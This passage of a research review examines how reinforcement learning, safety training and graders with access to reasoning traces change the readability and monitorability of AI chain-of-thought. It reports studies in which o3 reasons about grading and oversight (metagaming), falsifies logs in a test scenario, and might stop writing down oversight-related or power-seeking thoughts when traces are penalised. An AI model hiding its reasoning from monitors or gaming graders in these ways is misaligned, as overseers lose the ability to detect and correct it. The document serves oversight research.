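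| Test subject | Medium, 4,096 | Medium, 6,144 | Medium, 8,192 | Easy, 4,096 | Hard, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Science | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| General | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.36** | **0.34** | **0.29** | **0.39** | **0.21** |

A higher limit during training was associated with lower monitorability and slightly higher accuracy. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a loose limit allows redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor than the concise traces a tight limit produces. Most of the decline in monitorability comes from code and mathematics. The result for code is less certain because the scores of two monitors had a correlation of only 0.62 on code, compared with at least 0.88 on the four other test sets examined.

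Hard problems had a larger effect. The 0.18 difference between the easy and hard averages is twice the largest late gain in the first table. If a developer switched from easy problems to hard ones during a run, the switch could therefore outweigh the effect of several hundred more steps. The experiment does not test this directly, because each model was trained on only one level of difficulty.

The model may also have received less effective training in the hard run. If a model has a 1 in 16 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all 16 attempts fail about 36% of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to the update. At a 50% chance, this almost never happens. Xiong and colleagues similarly argue that training had little opportunity to settle the model into consistent patterns of reasoning because it rarely found correct answers to the hard problems. If so, part of the difference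 between easy and hard data comes from how much the model learned.

All these scores come from fixed test sets, but the mix of scored problems can still change, because the scoring rule skips any problem where the hint does not make the hinted answer more common. Suppose easy problems score 0.6 and hard ones 0.3, and each kind makes up half of the scored problems at first, for an average of 0.45. If the model learns to ignore hints on easy problems, and hard ones come to make up 80% of those still scored, the average falls to 0.36. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder test questions, so such a shift could account for a fall as large as the one in the mathematics run. Publishing the number of scored problems at each checkpoint, by difficulty, would show whether it did. The tables also give only one score per setting, without error bars, so small differences such as 0.36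 and 0.34 may be noise.

### Clearer on some tasks, vaguer on others

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) is more closely related to readability. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. Each run used 20,000 examples and rewarded the final answer.

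The researchers scored the traces in two ways. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from each trace and had GPT-4o-mini try to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The trace passed if the two results agreed. To measure causal importance, they cut the trace at successive points and checked how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. A low value means that the model had effectively chosen its answer before it wrote the trace.

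Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance on 19. On a geometry task, the traces became more concrete, with slopes, equations of lines and a calculated intersection. On a task of rotating, mirroring and cropping matrices, the model could become more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. The algorithm and the number of examples were the same, so the task must account for much of the difference. If a run moved from geometry to matrices, it could easily seem that more training had made the reasoning vaguer.

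The study's geometry results for Qwen2.5-3B are inconsistent, however. The model's geometry traces improve in the main text, but both scores fall on the same task in an appendix. In the appendix's example, the earlier traces included an explanation of what an altitude of a triangle is, while the later ones included only an instruction to use the formula for the orthocentre, the point where the altitudes meet. The contrast between geometry and matrices is therefore less reliable than the counts over all 40 tasks.

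Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of these tasks without a trace, and tested this by training other copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores ended up low, those copies did about as well as the ones that wrote traces. On tasks where at least one score stayed high, writing a trace raised final accuracy by 18 percentage points. If a trace does not affect the answer, rewarding correct answers does little to keep the trace informative. Sufficiency did rise reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

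Sufficiency differs from readability. After training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, a Llama model's entire trace was "reasoning process here", a readable placeholder copied from the prompt, with no reasoning in it. Longer traces also tended to score higher on sufficiency, with a correlation of 0.59 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

In the same study, adding the sufficiency score to the reward raised both sufficiency and causal importance, while accuracy stayed about the same. The traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, but their vocabulary was less varied than after supervised fine-tuning. If a developer introduced such a term halfway through a run, a decline in sufficiency and causal importance could turn into an improvement, while the number of different words might still fall.

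### The branching experiment

To separate the effect of more training from the effect of a change in data or settings, a researcher can train copies of one checkpoint for the same additional amount and compare them. One copy continues unchanged, and each of the others has one change. For R1-Zero, two copies would start from step 8,200, one keeping the limit of 32,768 tokens and the other using 65,536.

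Suppose the average unreadability score is 2.5 at the branching point. After 1,000 more steps, it is 2.6 in the copy with the old limit and 3.4 in the copy with the new one. Someone with checkpoints only from the actual run would see a rise from 2.5 to 3.4 and might attribute all 0.9 points to the extra steps. The branches show that 1,000 steps under the old settings add 0.1 and the new limit adds the other 0.8. Both copies should answer the same test questions under the same test limit, or the comparison would also include the effect of cutting off one copy's traces.

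Copies trained for the same number of steps may not receive the same amount of training. If traces average 10,000 tokens under the old limit and 16,000 under the new one, 1,000 steps of 512 traces generate about 5.1 billion and 8.2 billion tokens, respectively. The copy with the higher limit reaches 5.1 billion after 625 steps. Comparing the copies at equal steps and again at equal tokens shows whether the conclusion depends on the unit. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) compares models at equal steps. One model alternates between research tasks and long-document tasks in three stages, while the other trains only on research tasks for the same total number of steps.

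A copy needs the optimiser's saved state as well as the weights. The optimiser is the part of the training software that turns the learning signal into changes to the weights. It stores running averages of earlier updates, which released checkpoints often leave out. Restarting the optimiser can by itself affect the model. In NVIDIA's second run, resetting the optimiser and the reference model was the only change, and test scores that had been getting worse began to improve. A researcher who has to restart the optimiser for one copy should also restart it for the unchanged copy.

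The experiment also needs several seeds. Liang and colleagues used a design close to branching to study accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B from the same starting point with the same recipe, changed only how the training data was selected, weighted or mixed, and ran each of 13 setups with 12 seeds. After three seeds, the method that kept the half of the responses with the strongest learning signal ranked first among the data-selection methods. After 12 seeds, it was 0.38 points below ordinary training.

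With 12 seeds, the best selection method was 0.08 points ahead of ordinary training, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to +0.82. With the same variation between seeds, an interval based on three seeds would extend about 2.9 points in each direction, while the averages of all the selection and weighting methods, including ordinary training, were within 0.97 points of each other. A readability study would have its own level of noise, but a difference between two single training runs could just as easily come from the seed.

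The choice of test questions can also decide which copy looks better. Liang and colleagues ranked nine versions of another Qwen model on a balanced set of mathematics, logic and science tests, then on a set with mostly mathematics and no logic. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. Readability scores from a branching experiment should therefore cover every subject in the training data, with a separate result for each.

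The result of a branch also depends on the training that came before it. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, found that a low token limit early in training reduced the length and diversity of responses even after the developers raised the limit. The effect was stronger when the early limit was lower and had been in place for longer. A copy that gets a higher limit at step 8,200 may therefore behave differently from a model that had the higher limit from the start. Branching at an early and a late checkpoint would show how much the timing matters. For a change of data, the researcher can also train one copy on mathematics and then code, and another on the same amounts of each in the reverse order.

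Compute is the main obstacle. R1-Zero used about 9,700 GPU-hours per 1,000 steps on average. Running two copies for 1,000 steps with 12 seeds each would need about 233,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what the entire original run used. Researchers who have only the saved checkpoints can compare those from the same stage and estimate a separate slope for each stage. In the run that *R-Horizon* describes, this gives stretches of 600, 800 and 280 steps. The developers would still need to publish what each batch contained, because a filter can change the data mixture within a stage.

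## Training stages before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage isolates changes that happen during that stage, but most outside researchers have only the released model. Its developer has usually fine-tuned it on example traces before reinforcement learning and given it safety training afterwards. Both stages can change how the model writes, so differences between released models can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

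### What a released model has been through

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, summarises two published recipes. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned R1 on a small set of curated long traces and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned again on the best outputs of the resulting model and finished with more reinforcement learning. Qwen3's developers followed a similar order. R1 therefore differs from R1-Zero in its fine-tuning as well as its reinforcement learning, so the difference in readability between them does not isolate the effect of more reinforcement learning.

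Here are invented unreadability scores for two models, the newer of which had ten times as much reinforcement learning:

| Point in training | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on traces | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| After safety training (release) | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The released models differ by 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning added 0.3 points to the older model and 0.4 to the newer one, so it explains only 0.1 of the gap. The newer model's worse starting point explains 0.6, and the different effects of safety training explain the remaining 1.0. Later training can also hide the effect of reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning worsens the score by 1.5 points and later fine-tuning on clean traces improves it by 1.5, the released model will look as if reinforcement learning had done nothing.

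Some released reasoning models have had no reinforcement learning. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for the Metis-1.6 models, describes fine-tuning on 120 billion tokens of long reasoning traces and then on 80 billion tokens of more varied data. The larger run produced a model that scored 60% on AIME. The developer went on to reinforcement learning but found that it shortened the model's reasoning but reduced its breadth, and released the checkpoint from before that stage. A researcher who assumed that every model with long traces had been through reinforcement learning would misclassify this one.

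OpenAI has published results from one monitorability test suite for o3 and for the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Using the same tests removes one source of error, but all four are released models, so a trend across them would still combine the effects of every training stage.

### o3 before and after safety training

OpenAI's o3 became known for traces that repeat odd phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". When nostalgebraist asked it to think about a string of these words, its trace repeated one 14-word sequence 14 times before continuing. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who has read many of OpenAI's unpublished traces, at first attributed this entirely to capability training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems.

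But o3 also had safety training. Its system card describes deliberative alignment, a method that trains the model to reason about OpenAI's safety policies when it answers a potentially unsafe request. According to Schoen, this stage included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning traces, so it could change their style directly.

Schoen later got access to checkpoints from before safety training. He reported that the repeated phrases were much rarer in them, and concluded that the most degenerate examples from the released o3 seem to result directly from safety training. This surprised him because he had thought OpenAI believed its safety training had little effect on readability.

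That conclusion rests on Schoen's reading. OpenAI has released a few transcripts from these checkpoints, but no readability scores or counts of repeated phrases at each checkpoint. In their metagaming study, Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured other properties of the same checkpoints. The share of traces in which the model identified a scenario as a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during capability training, although this training included no alignment scenarios. On capability tests the share stayed at zero. The model did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly, so it may have come to mention tests more often without becoming better at recognising them.

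They also compared the last of these checkpoints with the released o3. The table gives the share of traces with metagaming, or reasoning about grading and oversight:

| Scenario | Late in capability training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Someone who tested only the released model would conclude from the log scenario that capability training produces almost no metagaming. In the quiz scenario, they would attribute to capability training 31 percentage points of metagaming that appeared later. The earlier check on the log scenario showed that longer traces do not explain the rise during capability training.

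The table does not isolate safety training either, because the checkpoints cover only part of o3's capability training and the interval before release may include more of that training. In the log scenario, the released model also falsified far fewer logs, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether it had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing such thoughts down.

Even a complete set of counts might not assign the repeated phrases to one stage, because the effect of safety training may depend on what came before. Suppose a developer could train four versions of a model and count the traces with repeated phrases in every 100:

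| | No safety training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| **No capability training** | 0 | 0 |
| **Capability training** | 1 | 12 |

In this invented case, safety training adds 11 such traces, but only if capability training has already altered the model's vocabulary. Most of the repetition requires both stages. The o3 evidence lacks the top right cell, which OpenAI could fill by giving the same safety training to a copy of the model from before capability training.

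### Terms that changed meaning

Traces can become hard to read in ways other than repetition. OpenAI and Apollo counted four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", across five alignment scenarios on checkpoints from before safety training. The model rarely used these words early in capability training. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be grading the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms because they look less strange than "disclaim" or "illusions".

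The two changes multiply. If a word's frequency rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens while the share of its uses that are outside references rises from 20% to 80%, the outside references increase twentyfold, from 0.02 to 0.40 per 1,000 tokens. The ordinary uses barely change, from 0.08 to 0.10. A plain word count would show a fivefold increase but not the change in what the word refers to.

However, a word can refer to something more often without changing its meaning. In ordinary English, "watchers" can already mean people who check someone's work, so the word will refer to graders more often if the model writes more about them. Metagaming rose over the same checkpoints, so a change of topic probably accounts for part of the result. To separate a change of topic from a change in meaning, researchers could give new readers only the passages about grading from each checkpoint and test whether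 the readers identify the right referent. If readers do worse on the later passages, the change in meaning has made the traces harder to follow.

"Redwood" is a clearer case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed METR's tests to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI and Apollo suggest that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. A reader who takes the word literally will be able to parse the sentence but will misunderstand it.

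In a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*RL's a Hell of a Drug*), Schoen added that words such as "vantage" and "illusions" start out about as common as in 2017 web text and become far more frequent during capability training. They are also more frequent per reasoning token on GPQA than in alignment tests, so the alignment scenarios do not explain them. He estimated that the words make sense about a third of the time. Safety training may therefore have caused most of the extreme repetition, but it did not introduce the unusual vocabulary.

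The interviewer guessed that a penalty on long traces forces the model to write in shorthand, but noted that the model also copies out whole questions and repeats itself, which a strong penalty should discourage. Schoen's best guess is that the traces have room for unnecessary text and that nothing pulls the language back towards standard English. Some words get repeated for no particular reason, and the model sometimes finds a use for them.

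### Three explanations for drift

Schoen has publicly argued about the causes with nostalgebraist and with 1a3orn, another pseudonymous blogger. All three think that o3's repeated phrases serve little or no purpose, and none claims that o3 invented a new language. They disagree about what outcome-based reinforcement learning does to a model's language when nobody intervenes.

Schoen holds that meanings drift unless something counteracts it. He compares traces from before safety training to the notes on his phone, which make sense to him but might not to anyone else. Besides o3, he points to R1-Zero, whose poor readability led DeepSeek-AI to add fine-tuning on readable traces and a language reward when it trained R1. He also cites a Meta report on a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered that model's reward and declined early in training, but it could increase later, after some attempts containing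 it had succeeded. On this view, a trace in clean, friendly English should make researchers suspect that the developer has put pressure on it.

nostalgebraist considers o3 the outlier. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models all write traces much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. Even setting aside the repeated phrases, nostalgebraist finds the early o3 transcripts less readable than those of any other model they have used. They think readability depends on details of the training setup and the starting model, and that the pressure to solve problems does not strongly determine it.

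They also object that no evidence could count against Schoen's claim, because he can treat unreadable traces as evidence of drift and attribute readable ones to a countermeasure that outsiders cannot see. For example, Schoen first cited R1's unreadable traces as evidence, but when nostalgebraist said that R1 was readable when served properly, Schoen replied that DeepSeek-AI had trained it to be. The one intervention on o3's traces that outsiders know something about seems to have made them worse. Schoen answered that this point confuses fine-tuning on traces during safety training with rewarding traces that sound helpful and harmless.

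The objection is a good reason not to use any particular readable model as evidence for Schoen's view. It does not rule out the evidence from the o3 checkpoints, which come from one model at different points in its capability training. The survey of readable models is also limited, because it covers released models whose training before and after reinforcement learning is mostly secret. Their readability shows that reinforcement learning is compatible with clear traces, but not that the traces would have stayed clear without help.

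1a3orn puts more weight on earlier training, especially midtraining. In this stage, which falls between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers train on selected data that may include reasoning traces. If a developer trains a new model on an older model's traces, the new model will probably pick up the old one's style. 1a3orn suspects that the GPT-5 models started from o3's traces. If so, the odd words in the GPT-5 models' reasoning are not independent evidence that reinforcement learning causes drift.

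1a3orn's best evidence comes from DeepSeek V3.2, whose traces become terser as they go on and occasionally switch to Chinese. Some of the model's abbreviations used more tokens than the full words, so the terseness may not be compression, even though training penalised length. For example, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one, and restoring the full words in one passage of shortened animal names reduced the total from 92 tokens to 89. Some of the Chinese also confused two characters with the same pronunciation, an error people make when typing on phonetic keyboards. Since the model had no keyboard, it probably learned this error from people's hasty notes.

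This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, but not about why the model used it so often. Reinforcement learning could raise a style from 1% of a model's writing to 50% without adding any new words, and an overseer would still find the traces harder to read.

Developers train new models on traces from earlier ones. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes supervised training, early in the process, on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces. A checkpoint from step 0 of a new run can therefore already show the effects of reinforcement learning on previous models. Suppose the first model's unreadability score rises from 2.0 to 3.0, and the second model, which is first trained on the first model's traces, goes from 3.0 to 3.1.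 A plot of the second run alone would show almost no effect.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The comparison needs one base model, several kinds of starting traces, and reinforcement learning in which no grader sees the trace. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a similar design to study accuracy. The researchers began with a base model and a version of it with additional pretraining on relevant material. They fine-tuned one copy of each on reasoning traces and another on answers without traces. A standard instruction-tuned model was the fifth starting point.

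All five versions went through reinforcement learning in three settings, with scarce data, noisy rewards, or substitute rewards that needed no known answers. The version with additional pretraining and reasoning traces did best in every setting, while the instruction-tuned model stayed flat or got worse. Fine-tuning on traces also made the reasoning more faithful, so it better reflected how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is different from readability, but the study shows how much the result of the same reinforcement learning can depend on earlier training stages.

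For readability, one copy could start from traces in clear English and another from terse or odd ones. Each copy would then go through several training recipes, with different loss formulas and task mixtures. The three views would roughly predict:

| View | Clear start | Terse or odd start | Different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen | Meanings drift as the dose grows | Meanings drift further | Most recipes produce drift |
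| Nostalgebraist | Usually stays readable | Depends on the recipe | Large differences; few resemble o3 |
| 1a3orn | Stays clear | Stays terse or odd | Smaller differences than between starts |

The clear start is the most informative. If words kept the same meanings in long runs from it under most recipes, that would count against Schoen's claim about the default, and hidden pressure couldn't explain the result because the developer would have documented that there was none. If the language drifted under most recipes, o3 would look less like an outlier. The other columns help distinguish nostalgebraist's view from 1a3orn's, though the two overlap because nostalgebraist also expects the starting model to matter.

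The runs would have to be long, because a model that starts out writing clearly might still do so after 500 steps but not after 10,000. The researchers should also score vocabulary, meaning and repetition separately, because Schoen's claim concerns meaning, which could drift without the model becoming repetitive.

### Graders that could read the trace

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward is not supposed to depend on the reasoning trace. If a grader can read the trace, however, the reward may depend on it, and the run is no longer a test of what happens to traces without training pressure. Claude's readable traces had seemed to support the idea that traces stay readable if they are readable before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic had reportedly stopped rewarding traces directly, starting with Claude 4.5, but later disclosures weakened that argument.

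Anthropic reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from graphical interface use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score how good a response seems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentage for them. The company does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In a separate test, replacing the model's traces with paraphrases did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so at least on those problems the model does not seem to depend on information hidden in the traces' wording.

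A grader's small preference for tidy traces can have a large effect under some training formulas. Suppose that all 16 attempts at a question are correct and would normally earn a reward of 1, but the grader dislikes an odd phrase in one trace and gives that attempt 0.95. Under the advantage formula that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. A reward of 0.99 would produce the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels out the size of the penalty. If the grader couldn't see the traces, all 16 rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from these attempts.

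Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier accidental exposures. One affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training, and the other affected Opus 4. In an appendix, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because training has in effect put pressure on their traces. He suspects that Claude does not distinguish strongly between its trace and its answer, so rewards for polished answers also shape the trace. Examples used to start the training may also contribute. He does not think the accidental exposures were the main cause. If he is right, correcting the reward code would leave most of the pressure in place.

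Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. This has a 99.98% chance of finding at least one affected episode if 8% of episodes are affected, but only about a 1% chance if 0.01% are. A rare error therefore needs an automatic test, in which a program changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes. For models already trained, Anthropic could compare readability trends in the three affected areas with trends elsewhere. A difference would suggest that the exposure mattered, but similar trends would not rule out an effect, because a habit learned on office tasks could spread to other work.

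### The GPT-5.4 re-run

OpenAI found a similar problem when it built a system to scan its past training runs for graders with access to traces. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's 2026 report on the problem. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages.

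For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A flat score from one run shows only that the total change was small. Suppose the score is 0.70 before and after the affected stage, but the same training without the exposure would have raised it to 0.75. The exposure then lowered the final score by 0.05. A rise without the exposure is plausible, since Xiong and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can improve monitorability.

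A re-run provides the missing comparison between training with and without the exposure. If the model scores 0.70 in both runs, another change during training cannot have cancelled the exposure's effect, because both runs included that change. The re-run is therefore the stronger evidence, but a single re-run cannot detect effects smaller than the usual variation between seeds. The result may not apply to GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose training and traces may respond differently to the same grader.

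Both checks can also miss a change that does not affect the monitorability score. Redwood Research imagines that 0.1% of the affected traces mention a misaligned wish for power and that the grader penalises only those. They would make up 15 in a million of all traces (1.5% × 0.1%). The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the score would not change.

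The review mistakenly gives this product as 150 in a million, which makes the pressure look ten times larger than it is. It also supposes that the whole training run may have had about ten trillion tokens. If so, the penalised traces would contain about 150 million tokens, roughly as many as 18 steps of R1-Zero's training with traces of 16,000 tokens. That is much less than the review's argument suggests, though it might still be enough to remove a rare habit.

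OpenAI ran further experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one affected more samples than the accidents had in any released model, and the tracked properties did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties but notes that others, such as rare remarks about misaligned goals, might change faster. Redwood says OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the exposure would otherwise have caused, and puts the chance that the exposure suppressed concerning remarks at about 3%.

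The test of the graders could be more sensitive. Graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If those two disagree on 3% of attempts, disagreement on an extra 1% caused by the trace could go unnoticed. Redwood Research recommends instead reporting the average difference in reward, relative to the overall spread of rewards. Random disagreements cancel out in this average, which makes a consistent penalty easier to detect. With rewards of 0 or 1, 100,000 attempts and random disagreement on 3% of them, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.0005. A grader that marked down 1% of attempts because of their traces would shift the average by 0.01, or about 18 standard errors. The calculation should average over several prompts, since a change of wording can also shift rewards consistently.

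Even a perfect monitorability result would not show whether the exposure changed readability. A grader that scores tidy prose slightly higher could make traces easier to read without affecting how much they reveal. OpenAI could test this by having the same judge score the readability of traces from both GPT-5.4 Instant runs on the same questions.

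## Selection of checkpoints and example transcripts

OpenAI's re-run of GPT-5.4 Instant gave the company two complete training runs to compare. Researchers who study readability usually have only some checkpoints from one run and a few quoted transcripts. The choice of which checkpoints to score, which runs to publish and which passages to quote can create or hide a trend, even if the judge is sound and the training conditions never changed.

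### The first and last checkpoints

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints takes the least work, but it misses everything in between. The first checkpoint is also often a poor baseline, because the model may not have learned the response format yet. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that after one pass through the training data, accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ranged from 7.3% to 73.2% across four runs. The paper attributes these early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the format. By the fifth pass, the runs had similar scores on code.

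If a judge marks down badly formatted traces, readability scores will start low because the model has not yet learned the format. A comparison of the first and last checkpoints will then be biased towards improvement. Suppose a model scores 0.70 at step 0, 0.85 at step 100, when it has learned the format, and 0.78 at the end, on a scale where 1 is perfectly readable. The first and last scores show a gain of 0.08, although readability fell by 0.07 after step 100.

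A run that starts from a fine-tuned model may not have this problem, but two checkpoints still give a noisy estimate of the change. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.042. A straight line fitted to 20 evenly spaced checkpoints estimates the same change with a standard deviation of about 0.022, if the errors are independent and the trend is linear.

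*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* is a good example of how to sample checkpoints and transcripts. It used a checkpoint every 50 steps, and its schedule, problems and token limits did not depend on the results. At each checkpoint, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight answers to each of 500 mathematics problems at each of four temperatures, producing 320,000 traces in total. The researchers did the same with crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles, and they followed two larger models on mathematics over ten checkpoints, up to step 450.

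One study measured how often reasoning models change approach partway through a trace, as in "wait, let's re-evaluate". It did not measure readability. DeepSeek-AI had highlighted one such passage, and a few striking excerpts like it had encouraged the idea that these models have sudden insights. The study's systematic sample gave a very different impression. Only about 6.3% of traces contained a change of approach, the share did not rise with training, and these traces were usually less accurate than the others.

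### Decline from a peak

Measuring decline from the highest score so far makes readability seem to fall even when it is flat. Suppose the true score is 0.80 at every checkpoint and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. Six early checkpoints might score 0.78, 0.81, 0.79, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.78. Their average is 0.80, but the highest score is 0.04 too high because it has the largest positive error. A later checkpoint has its own error, which averages zero, so it will probably score below 0.84.

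The expected size of the illusion grows with the number of early checkpoints:

| Early checkpoints | Excess of the highest score, in standard deviations | Apparent decline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.056 |

If six early checkpoints and one later checkpoint are all equally likely to score highest, the later one has a six in seven chance of scoring below the best early one.

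The bias is smaller if the checkpoints share part of their error, for example because they all answer the same slightly unrepresentative questions. If half the error variance is shared, the apparent decline after six checkpoints shrinks from 0.038 to 0.027.

Comparing the average of the six early scores with the average of six late ones avoids the problem. But readability might really rise and then fall, in which case the researcher would want to measure the decline from the peak. The researcher can then use half the traces from each checkpoint to find the peak and the other half to measure the decline. This removes the bias from sampling error, because errors in the second half don't influence the choice of peak, but a brief fluctuation in the model itself would still affect both halves.

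### The best checkpoint and the surviving run

Developers often keep the checkpoint that scores best on a validation set, the questions they held back from training. This usually hides a decline in readability. Garbled attempts are more likely to end in a wrong answer, so developers who select for accuracy tend to get clear traces and a checkpoint from before any collapse. If the random errors in accuracy and readability have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the most accurate of six equivalent checkpoints overstates readability by half of 0.038, or about 0.02.

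The bias can go the other way if the most accurate checkpoint also writes the longest traces and the judge penalizes length. But researchers can't assume that accuracy and length go together. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared them across repeated runs with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero. The correlation was 0.89 over five runs of one model and −0.52 over three runs of another. These are too few runs to safely base a correction on either figure.

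Picking the best checkpoint also changes the dose. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters for 200 steps on grade-school mathematics, using two seeds. With one seed, accuracy peaked at step 150 and ended 3.3 points lower; with the other, it peaked at the last step. Someone who kept the best checkpoint from each run would compare doses of 150 and 199 steps, even though the runs were equally long.

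Publishing only the runs that stayed readable hides the decline in the others. Suppose a developer starts ten runs, each with a readability score of 0.80. Seven stay at 0.80 and three fall to 0.30, so the developer abandons those three and publishes the rest. The published trend is flat, but the average over all ten runs fell to 0.65.

Leaving out a failed run is sometimes acceptable. In the same grade-school mathematics experiments, a run with a learning rate of 0.00003 reached its highest accuracy at step 30 and then lost 10 points. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and that setting was evidently too high. Researchers studying well-tuned training could exclude the run if they set the exclusion rule before looking at readability, but those studying what training does by default should include it.

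Outside researchers also depend on the developer's choice of run. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports averages over three training runs of a language agent, including 64% on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The best run scored 72%. The released model is based on that run's seed, after retraining with a modified reward, so anyone who downloads it gets a model derived from the best run.

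Selection could exaggerate declines in readability if a collapse into gibberish is easier to publish than a finding of no change. But a finding of no change is also worth publishing. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (Julian H, RohanS and colleagues, January 2026), a project from the SPAR research programme, starts from the view that trace monitoring may become a core part of AI safety if advances in capability do not significantly degrade monitorability. On that view, good evidence of no decline matters as much as good evidence of decline.

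### Many traces from one run

A training run is one outcome of a partly random process. In *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that locate buttons and menus on a screen, the seed controlled which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order, and the random choices in its attempts. The starting weights were identical, and the model always chose the most probable token during testing, so any difference in the results had to come from training. On each of the three tests, three runs differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

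Extra traces from one run reduce only part of the uncertainty. For a readability score averaged over several runs with equal numbers of traces,

standard error² = (variance between runs ÷ number of runs) + (variance between traces ÷ total number of traces)

If runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.03 and individual traces with one of 0.2, the standard errors are:

| Design | Total traces | Standard error |
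|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 100 traces | 100 | 0.036 |
| 1 run, 10,000 traces | 10,000 | 0.030 |
| 5 runs, 100 traces each | 500 | 0.016 |

Five runs with 500 traces in total give a better estimate than one run with 10,000. A researcher who had only the single large run and ignored the variance between runs would report a 95% interval of about ±0.004, when the correct one is about ±0.06.

This limit applies to *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* too. All 320,000 mathematics traces from its smallest model come from a single run. The paper's standard errors account for many traces answering the same problem, but not for variation between seeds. The runs on other tasks and models give some reassurance, because changes of approach were uncommon and rarely helped there as well.

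In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each without retraining them, changing only the test seed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 5 to 15 percentage points and was largest on small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

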